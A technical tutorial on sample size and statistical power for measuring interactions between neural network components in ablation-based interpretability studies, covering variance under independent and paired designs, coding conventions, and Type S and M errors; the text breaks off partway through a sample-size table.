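# Sample size and statistical power when measuring interactions between neural network components

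## Component interactions and where the noise comes from

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. Most recent work concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text and are nearly all transformers. A transformer consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. Researchers call such a part a component if they can disable it on its own. A learned feature, a recurring pattern in the network's internal activity, also counts.

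Two components interact when disabling both changes the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from disabling each alone. Interactions matter because researchers usually score components one at a time and then draw conclusions about groups. They are hard to measure because an interaction is a difference between differences, and every term can carry error. Statisticians expect interactions to be much noisier than single effects when measurements are independent, but this need not be true in neural networks, where a researcher can repeat every measurement on exactly the same inputs.

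### Four runs and one subtraction

Researchers disable a component by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the set of numbers it passes on) with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. The last method is also called patching. A run is one pass of a prompt through the model with a chosen set of components ablated. Each run yields one number, the output metric. A common choice is the logit difference. The model gives every candidate next word a score, called a logit, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

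Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model, 2.5 after ablating A, 2.3 after ablating B and 1.2 after ablating both. The single effect of a component is the drop in the metric when it alone is ablated, so A has a single effect of 0.5 and B one of 0.7. The joint effect is 1.8. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

1.8 − (0.5 + 0.7) = +0.6

A positive interaction means that the pair matters more than expected from the single effects, and a negative one means that it matters less. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers two idealised circuits, one that works only if A and B both work (AND) and one that works if either does (OR). The arithmetic below uses a metric that is 1 when the circuit works and 0 when it fails.

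| Case | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| AND circuit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Interactions in real models can be positive or negative. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports ablations of the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on prompts that give the year an event began and require a later year for its end. Ablating MLP1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is the excess over the sum of the separate effects, +0.216, which suggests that each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. The interaction between MLP0 and MLP2 was −0.391.

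Negative values like that one are typical of a chain, in which one component processes another's output. Suppose A adds 1 to the metric directly, and B takes A's output as input and adds a further 0.5. Ablating A lowers the metric by 1.5, ablating B lowers it by 0.5, and ablating both lowers it by 1.5, so the interaction is −0.5. Every step in this network is linear, and the interaction is negative because both single effects include the 0.5 that A contributes through B.

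If neither component feeds into the other, they can interact only through a non-linearity downstream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a component and the signals that bypass it. In their result, the interaction equals the change in the component, times the change in the bypassing signals, times the average curvature of the downstream computation. It is zero if that computation is affine (linear plus a constant).

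### Higher orders and the game-theory sign

The number of components in an interaction is its order, written s. Let Y(R) be the metric with the set R ablated, so that Y(∅) is the intact model. For a set T of s components, the interaction is

I(T) = − Σ (−1)^(s − |R|) · Y(R), summed over every subset R of T, including the empty set and T itself.

A set of s components has 2^s subsets, so a pair takes four runs, a triple eight, and a set of four sixteen. With s = 1, the formula gives the single effect, Y(∅) − Y(A). For a triple, the interaction is the joint effect of all three components, minus the three pairwise joint effects, plus the three single effects. This is the part of the joint effect that the single effects and pairwise interactions don't predict. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform.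 The interactions of all non-empty subsets of a group, including the single effects, add up exactly to the group's joint effect.

Papers that borrow from game theory start from the other end. They describe a run by the components left intact, a set called a mask or a coalition, and write v(S) for the metric when only S is intact. The function v is the value function. Their basic quantity for a pair is the second difference:

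v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S)

If S is every component except A and B, the second difference in the example is 3.0 − 2.3 − 2.5 + 1.2 = −0.6, which is minus the interaction. The two conventions agree at order 3 and have opposite signs again at order 4. In general, they differ by a factor of (−1)^(s+1) at order s. This factor doesn't affect the noise, but it can reverse the interpretation of a result. The convention can change even within a single paper, so readers have to check the sign. For example, Vaidvanathan and colleagues use joint minus single effects for sets of components, but the second difference for one component against the rest of the model.

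### The background of a measurement

The four runs above left every other component intact. The state of those other components is the background, and changing it can change the interaction. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's effect after a set of others is removed equals its single effect plus all its interactions, of every order, with members of that set. The same algebra applies to pairs, so if a third component C is ablated in all four runs, the interaction of A and B becomes I(A, B) + I(A, B, C).

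If the pair has an interaction of +0.6 in the intact model and the triple has one of −0.4, the pair's interaction is +0.2 once C is gone. Averaging the two backgrounds, with and without C, at equal weight gives +0.4. All three values are correct. The +0.6 describes the model as it normally operates, and the average describes how A and B combine over a range of damaged versions of it. Interaction indices such as Shapley's and Banzhaf's are averages of this kind, but they weight the backgrounds differently.

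The choice matters for backup components, which do little until another component fails; GPT-2 small has well-documented examples. Gong and colleagues show that measurements of single components in the intact model can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and a component that does nothing. Measuring the backup's pairwise interaction with the component it replaces distinguishes the two. But if the backup takes over only after two other components have failed, its pairwise interactions in the intact model are also zero, and finding it requires measuring the three-way interaction or using another background.

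### What varies from one measurement to the next

A forward pass, the computation behind a single run, adds almost no noise of its own. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gives identical results to the last bit. It also reports that a language model's forward pass contains no operation that depends on which processor core finishes first, contrary to the common belief that parallel hardware causes noise by adding numbers in an unpredictable order. Results do shift slightly with the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, but a researcher can largely ignore this if the hardware, software and batches stay the same for all four runs.

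For one prompt and one fixed set of replacement activations, an interaction is a computable number with no sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) makes the same point about single effects, which become random variables only when the prompt or the replacement varies.

The choice of prompts is usually the largest source of variation. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. This variation depends on how wide a range of prompts the researcher samples. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish between variation from drawing new prompts of the same kind and variation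 from rephrasing them, and they found that different sentence templates activate different sets of components. An estimate from a thousand prompts built on one template is therefore precise for that template but may not apply to many others.

A language model can process the same prompt under all four conditions, so variation between prompts need not add separate noise to each run. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) notes that pairing the clean and altered runs in this way can cancel the variation they share. Factorial clinical trials calculate an interaction from the same four conditions, giving patients treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction on the additive scale as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where each p is the response rate in one group. Each group in these trials consists of different patients and adds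 its own sampling error.

Replacement activations add noise if the researcher draws them at random, for instance from randomly chosen donor prompts. Many datasets instead pair each prompt with one fixed donor, so the donor's influence becomes part of the prompt variance. When the replacement is an average activation, the average comes from a finite reference sample. Its error is the same in every run, so testing on more prompts does not reduce it.

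Text generation is another source of noise. A chatbot normally picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so a metric based on written answers, such as a grade for correctness, can change when the same run is repeated. Computing the metric directly from the logits avoids this.

Masks add noise only to interactions averaged over backgrounds. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so any pair of heads has 2^142 possible backgrounds, or about 6 × 10^42. That is too many to run, so researchers sample masks, and the variation in the estimate from one sample to another is called mask variance. A pairwise interaction measured in the intact model has no mask variance. If the metric also comes from logits and the replacements are fixed, the prompts are the only remaining source of noise.

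### Standard error and power

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repetitions of the whole experiment with freshly drawn prompts. For n independent prompts, it equals the standard deviation of the interaction across prompts divided by the square root of n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For MLP1 and MLP2, Vaidvanathan and colleagues report an interaction of +0.216 ± 0.013 from 1,000 prompt pairs, where ±0.013 is the 95% interval. That implies a standard error of about 0.0066 and a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.21, which is nearly as large as the interaction itself, so an estimate from a single prompt would have been close to useless.

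Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. The usual test detects an interaction when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a false positive in 5% of cases where there is no interaction. If the true interaction is 1.96 standard errors, the test detects it about half the time. Power reaches 80% when the true interaction is 2.8 standard errors, roughly 0.019 in the MLP experiment. When power is low, failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

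### Metric and ablation type

A standard error describes uncertainty about one well-defined quantity, and changing the metric changes that quantity. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. Ablating component A lowers its logit difference by 1, ablating component B does the same, and ablating both lowers it by exactly 2.

| Metric | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
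|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.731 | +0.078 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the logit difference instead starts at −1, the interaction in probability is −0.078. If it starts at 1.5, accuracy stays at 1 until both components are removed, so the interaction in accuracy is +1. A and B are exactly additive in logits in every case. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They trust the logit difference most because a transformer adds its components' outputs together, and the logit difference is nearly linear in that sum.

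A larger sample makes such an interaction easier to detect. Geneticists have faced this problem when looking for gene-environment interactions in very large datasets. According to *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, any non-linear rescaling of an additive trait induces interactions, given enough power. Interactions in which an effect changes sign are the exception, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the values can remove them. For example, ablating A might hurt the model on some prompt while B is intact but help it once B is gone.

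The type of ablation matters for a similar reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because it may not be a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes a component's average output as well as its response to the particular prompt. Mean ablation removes only the response.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat the ablation types as different strengths of one intervention. Their task asks whether a statement is true or false, and every prompt has a partner with the opposite answer. They moved the activation of one or two central neurons in steps towards its value on the partner prompt and tracked how much downstream units contributed to the verdict. Over this range the contributions changed almost linearly, so a full swap alters them about twice as much as a move to the midpoint.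 Zero and mean ablation fall on the same scale, at points that differ from prompt to prompt.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interactions for all six pairs among the first four MLP layers, first with mean ablation and then with activations from a partner prompt. Each interaction had the same sign under both methods, but the sizes could differ. On the same 1,000 prompt pairs, the interaction between MLP2 and MLP3 was +0.134 ± 0.013 with mean ablation and +0.087 ± 0.010 with partner-prompt activations. More prompts would narrow both intervals but would not close the gap between them.

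## How repeated subtraction changes the variance

When two measurements have independent errors, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Calculating an interaction takes several subtractions, so its noise depends on how many measurements it combines and whether their errors are independent. The errors are independent if the researcher draws fresh prompts for every measurement, but usually not if the researcher reuses the same prompts.

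### Independent runs

Call each combination of intact and ablated components a cell, so that an interaction of order s has 2^s cells. Suppose that a researcher draws n fresh prompts for each cell and that the output metric has variance σ² from one run to the next. The average of a cell then has variance σ²/n. The interaction adds some of these averages and subtracts the others, so each has a weight of +1 or −1. Only the square of the weight affects the variance, and the square is always 1. The total is therefore

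Var = 2^s σ² / n

The variance of the estimate is 2σ²/n for a single effect, 4σ²/n for a pairwise interaction and 8σ²/n for a three-way interaction. Each further order multiplies the standard error by √2, or about 1.4.

Higher orders also use more runs, because they have more cells. If the researcher can afford only N runs in total and divides them equally, each cell gets n = N/2^s of them, and the variance becomes

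Var = 2^s σ² / (N/2^s) = 4^s σ² / N

The standard error is now 2^s σ/√N, which doubles with each order. The table shows both cases for σ = 1.

| Order | Cells | Standard error, 100 runs per cell | Standard error, 1,600 runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both formulas assume that every cell has the same variance. Ablation can change how much a model's output varies, and σ² then stands for the average variance of the cells.

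Independent noise is unavoidable when each run trains a model from a new random seed. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on paying contributors to open research challenges, measures interactions between changes that people propose to a machine-learning system. Its runs have a standard deviation of 0.038. The paper calculates that an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score needs 132 runs, 33 in each of four cells, to reach 1.96 standard errors. A test with that many runs would still miss the interaction about half the time. In one experiment with ten seeds per cell, the paper predicted a positive interaction with a 95% interval that excluded zero, and the prediction failed.

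A researcher who doesn't need to separate interactions by order can avoid the factor of 2^s. Gong and colleagues compare a component's effect after removing a set of other components with its effect in the intact model. This takes four cells however large the set is, because the set is always kept or removed as a whole. The result is the sum of the component's interactions, of every order, with members of the set. With independent noise, the variance of this sum is 4σ²/n, whereas for a set of three, the four-way interaction alone would have a variance of 16σ²/n. However, the researcher can't tell from the sum which order is responsible, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel within it.

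### Two codings of one data set

Textbooks on experimental design give correct results that seem to contradict the 4^s formula because they use a different unit for the interaction. Georgia Tech's *Full Factorial Experiments at Two Levels* (2009), a set of lecture slides, gives the variance of every effect in a balanced experiment as 4σ²/N, whether a main effect or an interaction of any order. CADIO's *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding*, a guide for researchers who design behavioural interventions, concludes that coefficients of the same size have identical power at every order.

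The size of an interaction coefficient depends on how the regression codes the two states of each factor. Dummy coding uses 0 and 1, and effect coding uses −1 and +1. Both represent the interaction as the product of the factors' variables. Under dummy coding, the interaction coefficient is the full difference between differences. Under effect coding, switching a factor changes its variable by 2 instead of 1, so a main-effect coefficient is half the effect. A two-factor interaction involves two such changes, so its coefficient is a quarter of the full difference. In general, an order-s difference is 2^s times its effect-coded coefficient.

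In a balanced experiment, an effect-coded coefficient is the average of all N outputs after each has been multiplied by +1 or −1, so its variance is σ²/N at every order. Multiplying the coefficient by 2^s to recover the difference multiplies the variance by 4^s, which gives 4^s σ²/N again.

Lumley (2020), in *most multifactor intervetions have interactions*, fitted both codings to one simulated data set of 4,000 observations with a noise standard deviation of 1. The true mean is 0 without treatment, 1 with either treatment alone and 3 with both, so the true interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The table adds a third coding, −½ and +½, calculated from the effect-coded row by multiplying the coefficient of A by 2 and the interaction coefficient by 4. Standard errors are in brackets, and t is the interaction coefficient divided by its standard error.

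| Coding | Coefficient of A | Interaction coefficient | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.032 (0.046) | 0.933 (0.065) | 14.46 |
| −½ and +½ | 1.498 (0.032) | 0.933 (0.065) | 14.46 |
| −1 and +1 | 0.749 (0.016) | 0.233 (0.016) | 14.46 |

The t value is the same in every row, so no choice of coding, including effect coding, increases the power to detect an interaction. Lumley explains that under every coding, the test compares the same two models, one with an interaction and one without.

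The meaning of A's coefficient depends on the coding. With 0 and 1, it is the effect of A in the absence of B and uses only half of the data. With −½ and +½, it is the main effect, which is the average of A's effects with and without B, and uses all of the data. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and σ = 10, Gelman (2018), *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, finds a standard error of 1.26 for the interaction, 0.63 for the main effect and 0.89 for the effect at baseline. The standard error of an interaction is therefore twice that of a main effect from the same runs, but only √2 times that of a single effect measured with the other component intact. The factor of 16 in the title also depends on the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the main effect.

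The Georgia Tech slides use another convention, which halves the interaction with each added factor. Their example is an AT&T experiment on growing thin layers for semiconductors, with six thickness measurements for each of the sixteen combinations of four factors. If those 96 measurements are independent, every effect has a standard error of about 0.10. The slides give −0.345 for the interaction between deposition temperature and deposition time, and 0.020 for the four-way interaction. Without the halving, the estimates are −0.69 with a standard error of 0.20, and 0.16 with a standard error of 0.80. The halving makes the four-way estimate look more precise, but the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 0.2 either way.

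Researchers still disagree about whether interactions and main effects are likely to have coefficients of equal size. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, argues that equal size is a fair starting assumption when the scale of the factors is arbitrary. Its simulated experiments with 40 people gave about 35% power for both main effects and for the interaction. In a follow-up post, Gelman (2023) prefers to assume that an effect varies moderately between groups, such as 25 in one and 15 in the other. The main effect is then 20 and the full interaction is 10, and their coefficients under effect coding are 10 and 2.5. CADIO's guide says that very little is known about the size of interactions in behavioural science.

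Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, built a case where the main effects and the interaction have equal coefficients. The mean was 2.5 with both treatments and 0.5 in the other three cells, so all three coefficients were 0.5, and the power for each was 82% or 83%. Neither treatment has an effect alone in this case, and Jones considers it too contrived to expect in practice. Lumley gives means of 0, 1, 1 and 4 as an example of equal coefficients, but with those means the coefficient is 1 for each main effect and 0.5 for the interaction.

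Power depends on the size of a coefficient, not its sign, and the three coefficients are equal in size exactly when three of the four cells have the same mean. This condition is less artificial for a neural network than for a clinical trial, because idealised AND and OR circuits both have three equal cells. In the OR circuit, however, removing either component alone from the intact model has no effect, so the main effect of A comes entirely from the runs without B.

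For ablation, the full difference is the more natural unit. The scale isn't arbitrary, because a component is either intact or ablated and the metric is in logits or another fixed unit. If a researcher reports a single effect of 0.5 logits and an interaction of 0.6 logits, both are full differences, and the 2^s and 4^s formulas give their noise.

Weaker interventions make interactions harder to detect relative to single effects. Erramilli analyses interventions that push a component's activation with adjustable strength. If the metric responds smoothly and the push is small, a single effect is proportional to the strength and a pairwise interaction to its square. Halving the strength therefore halves the single effect and quarters the interaction, while independent noise stays the same. MRC CBU's simulations show the same pattern for factors with a narrow range.

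### The same prompts in every cell

A researcher who runs every prompt through all four cells can subtract within each prompt before averaging. Let a be 1 if component A is ablated and 0 if it is intact, and define b in the same way for B. The output for prompt c is

Y_c(a, b) = u_c − α_c a − β_c b − γ_c ab + run noise

For each prompt, u_c is the metric in the intact model, α_c and β_c are the two single effects, and γ_c is the interaction. The equation doesn't assume that the network is linear, because its four unknowns can fit any set of four outputs from a prompt exactly. Run noise is whatever would change if the researcher repeated the same run, such as randomly sampled text. It has variance τ² and is independent between runs.

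Leaving out the run noise, the four outputs are:

| Cell | Output | Weight in the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | u_c | −1 |
| A ablated | u_c − α_c | +1 |
| B ablated | u_c − β_c | +1 |
| Both ablated | u_c − α_c − β_c − γ_c | −1 |

The weighted sum is

(u_c − α_c) + (u_c − β_c) − u_c − (u_c − α_c − β_c − γ_c) = γ_c

The prompt's baseline u_c cancels, and so do both single effects. It doesn't matter how much easier one prompt is than another, or how much the single effects vary between prompts. The run noise doesn't cancel, because it is new in each of the four runs. The single effect of A is the intact output minus the output without A, which leaves α_c and two units of run noise. Averaged over n prompts, the variances are

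Var(interaction) = [Var(γ_c) + 4τ²] / n

Var(single effect of A) = [Var(α_c) + 2τ²] / n

The interaction is noisier than the single effect when Var(γ_c) + 2τ² is greater than Var(α_c). With a metric computed from logits and fixed replacement activations, τ² is practically zero, so the interaction is noisier only if it varies more between prompts than the single effect does. The same cancellation works at any order. An order-s interaction has variance [Var(I_c) + 2^s τ²]/n, where I_c is its value on prompt c, and the factor 2^s now applies only to the run noise.

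In an example where the interaction is less noisy, the standard deviations across prompts are 2.0 for u_c, 0.5 for α_c, 0.6 for β_c and 0.2 for γ_c. These four terms vary independently, and there is no run noise. The table gives the standard errors for 100 prompts per cell under three designs.

| Design | Single effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts in every cell | 0.287 | 0.415 |
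| Same prompts with and without A, fresh prompts when B changes | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Same prompts in all four cells | 0.050 | 0.020 |

With fresh prompts, the interaction has a larger error than the single effect, as the independent-noise formula predicts. With full pairing, the interaction's error is less than half that of the single effect and about a twentieth of what it was with fresh prompts. The partly paired design uses one set of prompts while B is intact and another while B is ablated, and subtracts the runs with and without A within each set. This cancels u_c and β_c, but α_c remains because it comes from different prompts in the two sets. Pairing one factor also benefits the interaction in MRC CBU's simulations, though these don't include single effects that vary from person to person.

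With full pairing, an interaction can have a smaller standard error than a single effect and still be harder to detect, because power also depends on the size of the effect. If the average single effect in this example is 0.5 and the average interaction is 0.04, the single effect is 10 standard errors from zero and the interaction is only 2.

The interaction can be noisier than the single effect when two components replace each other well. Suppose α_c has a standard deviation of 0.1, because ablating A alone hardly matters on any prompt, and γ_c has a standard deviation of 0.5, because prompts differ in how much they depend on at least one of the two components. With 100 prompts and no run noise, the standard error is 0.010 for the single effect and 0.050 for the interaction. Pairing cannot reduce the interaction's standard error further, because the remaining variation comes from differences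 in the interaction itself between prompts.

Run noise can also reverse the comparison. Suppose the researcher in the earlier, less noisy example switches to a metric based on sampled text, with τ = 0.5. The variance per prompt is then 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 for the single effect and 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04 for the interaction, so the interaction is noisier again. The two variances are equal when τ is about 0.32.

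The mechanism connecting two components gives some indication of which case to expect. In the table below, k_c is what an AND or OR circuit contributes to the metric on prompt c. In the chain, A contributes d_c directly and B adds g_c by processing A's output.

| Mechanism | Single effect of A | Single effect of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND circuit | k_c | k_c | −k_c |
| OR circuit | 0 | 0 | k_c |
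| Chain from A to B | d_c + g_c | g_c | −g_c |

With no run noise, the interaction in an AND circuit is as variable as either single effect. In a chain, it is as variable as the effect of B, and less variable than the effect of A if d_c and g_c vary independently. The interaction is more variable than both single effects only in the OR circuit, because the single effects there are always zero. None of the three circuits produces the fixed ratio of √2 that independent runs would give, though real components rarely match any of them perfectly.

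Psychologists use the same kind of pairing when each participant works under every condition. In *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations*, Langenberg, Janczyk and colleagues (2022) treat an interaction as a single number per participant, a difference of differences, and analyse it like any other paired difference. They give its variance as 2^k σ²(1 − ρ), where k is the number of two-level factors and ρ is the correlation between conditions. In their reaction-time example, σ² is 9,000 and ρ is 0.8, so the variance with two factors is 7,200. If ρ were 0.2, the variance would be 28,800, and the experiment would need 70 participants instead of 19 to detect a 58-millisecond interaction with 80% power.

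This formula assumes that every pair of conditions is equally correlated, which is a poor model of ablation. Under that assumption, a comparison of just two conditions has a variance of 3,600, half that of the interaction, so the interaction's standard error is still √2 times as large. The correlations would be equal if α_c, β_c and γ_c were the same on every prompt and all the remaining variation came from run noise. In a network, the single effect of A varies between prompts and appears in both cells without A. Those two cells therefore share variation that the other two lack, and the interaction subtracts it out. Langenberg and colleagues recommend using the full set of variances and covariances when correlations are unequal. With ablation data, the researcher can instead compute γ_c for each prompt and take its standard deviation.

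### Spurious interactions in a checkerboard function

Pairing removes only the errors that cells share, and cells measured on the same inputs don't always share errors. An experiment in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) shows this for interactions between a function's input features instead of between network components. To remove a feature, they replace it with random values and average the function's output over many samples. They then add and subtract these averages just as an ablation study adds and subtracts cells.

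The test function is a checkerboard in k dimensions. Its value switches between 0 and 1 whenever the input crosses into the next square along any of k features. Its only true interaction involves all k features, and every lower-order effect is zero. The experiment used ten features and 100 to 1,000,000 samples per average, with each estimate repeated on five random data sets.

With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that don't exist. For the three-feature checkerboard, these false effects disappeared as the number of samples grew, and the estimate of the three-way interaction became accurate. For the seven-feature checkerboard, the estimates reliably showed a high-order interaction, but Bordt and von Luxburg judged that measuring it precisely would take too many samples to be practical.

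The 2^s formula explains this pattern. If the board has equal numbers of 0 and 1 squares along each axis, randomising any of the k features gives an average of ½, and the true interaction is +½ or −½. Randomising a different set of features changes the colour of the square in an unrelated way, so the sampling errors of the averages are uncorrelated, even if every average uses the same random inputs. With m samples, each average has variance 1/(4m), and a spurious interaction of order s has standard error 2^(s/2)/(2√m).

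The next table applies this to the seven-feature board with 10,000 samples. The last column adds up the expected absolute values of all the spurious interactions of each order.

| Order | Number of interactions | Standard error of each | Expected total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.010 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.014 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.020 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.028 | 0.47 |
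| 6 | 7 | 0.040 | 0.22 |

Each spurious interaction is small, but those of order 4 add up to more than the true seven-way interaction of 0.5. Intermediate orders contribute the most because they contain the most combinations, even though the noise in each combination keeps growing with order. A million samples would reduce the spurious total across all orders from 1.86 to 0.19. For the three-feature board, the total is only 0.04 at 10,000 samples.

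The total is large because noise doesn't cancel out when absolute values are added. If the true interaction is zero, its signed estimate averages to zero over many repetitions, but the absolute value of that estimate doesn't. *Who Moved the Frontier?* proves a similar result for a payment rule that rewards positive interactions and ignores negative ones. If the ablations are noisy, the rule pays a positive amount on average for every pair that has no interaction.

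Bordt and von Luxburg also found spurious interactions in a trained model, a nearest-neighbour classifier for census data. They computed each average over 500, 5,000 or all 133,549 training examples. With 500, their plot showed effects of orders 4 and 5 that partly vanished with 5,000, and using the full data set changed little further. The plot adds up many interactions, and these totals were more precise than the individual values. Single effects were already precise with 500 examples, but many of the small higher-order interactions were still imprecise with 5,000.

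## Sample size and power for each interaction order

A variance formula turns into a sample size once the researcher chooses the smallest interaction that the experiment should be able to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the required number of independent prompts is

n = 7.85 V / δ²

where δ is the true size of the interaction and V is the variance that one prompt contributes. If every prompt goes through all the cells, V is the variance of the interaction across prompts. If each cell gets fresh prompts, V is 2^s σ² and n counts the prompts in each cell.

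The constant 7.85 is the square of 2.80 (before rounding), the number of standard errors the true interaction must be from zero for 80% power. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. The other 0.84 is needed because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of falling no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. For 90% power, 0.84 becomes 1.28 and the constant rises to 10.5. Testing thousands of pairs requires a stricter threshold than 1.96, which raises the constant further.

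Because δ is squared in the formula, detecting an interaction half as large takes four times as many prompts. The interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 in GPT-2 small was 0.216, with a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.21, so the formula gives only 8 prompts. With a sample this small, the researcher should use a t-test, which accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviation and requires about two more prompts.

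V usually has to be estimated from a pilot run. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for the circuits they find, so few published variances are available.

### Gelman's factor of 16

The best-known rule of thumb comes from statistician Andrew Gelman's post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. When independent measurements are divided equally among four cells, the interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Its ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many measurements.

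Suppose that a study has 80% power for the main effect, which is therefore 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, the interaction is only 0.7 of its own standard errors from zero. The chance that its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero is about 10%, so around 90% of such studies would miss a real interaction.

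The doubling of the standard error follows from algebra if the measurements are independent, but Gelman, in a 2023 follow-up, calls the half-size interaction "very clearly an assumption" about the subject under study and works through some alternatives. If a treatment has an effect of 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the main effect and the interaction are both 20, and the interaction needs 4 times the sample size. If the effects are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the main effect, and both need the same sample size. One reader of that post suggested telling researchers only that the confidence interval for an interaction will be twice as wide as for a main effect, and letting them supply their own guess about the interaction's size.

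What "half the size" means also depends on the units. Baranger's *Interaction analyses* measures both effects as correlations. A main effect of r = 0.25 needs 123 people, and an interaction of r = 0.125 needs about 500, which is 4 times as many instead of 16. In these units, an interaction needs 16 times as many people when it is a quarter the size of the main effect. The multiple for a half-size interaction is 4 with effect-coded coefficients and 16 with full differences. This explains much of the disagreement between Gelman and MRC CBU, whose simulations give main effects and interactions equal coefficients. MRC CBU does accept that the interaction may be only half as large if there is reason to think the second factor can weaken an effect but not reverse it.

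### Exaggerated and wrong-sign estimates

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In Gelman's example, the true interaction is 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error. They recommend calculating the risk of both after a study as well as before it.

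Both risks depend only on the ratio of the true effect to its standard error. The table gives them for a two-sided test, assuming normally distributed estimates.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 0.7 | 11% | 4% | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 | 29% | 0.1% | 1.8 times |
| 1.96 | 50% | under 0.1% | 1.4 times |
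| 2.8 | 80% | under 0.1% | 1.1 times |

As power increases, wrong signs become rare fairly quickly, but estimated effects are still exaggerated even at 50% power. In an ablation study, a wrong sign would mean reporting that two components back each other up when they form a chain, or the reverse.

For the same reason, Baranger warns against choosing a sample size from the effect found in a pilot study. Suppose a pilot with 11% power produced a significant interaction estimate 3.5 times as large as the true interaction. A researcher who puts this estimate into the formula will run about a twelfth of the prompts that the true interaction requires, and the follow-up will have about 13% power. It is safer to take the variance from the pilot and set δ to the smallest interaction that would matter.

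*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two error types help neither with designing studies nor with interpreting results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. This suits ablation, because two components that share a non-linear path will rarely have an interaction of exactly zero, and a large enough sample will make even a trivial interaction significant. Testing against a minimum m at the same threshold requires a larger sample, because δ − m replaces δ in the formula. If the true interaction is 0.2 logits and the minimum is 0.1, the test needs four times as many prompts as a test against zero.

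### Sample sizes for orders 1 to 4

If every cell uses fresh prompts, detecting an interaction of order s takes 7.85 · 4^s σ²/δ² runs in total, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the size of the interaction. The next table is based on a standard deviation of 2 logits and an effect of 0.5 logits for a single component. In one column, interactions of every order are also 0.5 logits. In the next, the effect halves with each increase in order.

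All four columns give the total number of runs needed for 80% power. In the last two, every prompt goes through all the cells, and the metric is computed from logits, so there is no run noise. The single effect is again 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts.

| Order | Independent, equal effects | Independent, halving effects | Paired, effect and spread in constant ratio | Paired, halving effects, constant spread |
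|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 502 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 2,010 | 8,040 | 128 | 504 |
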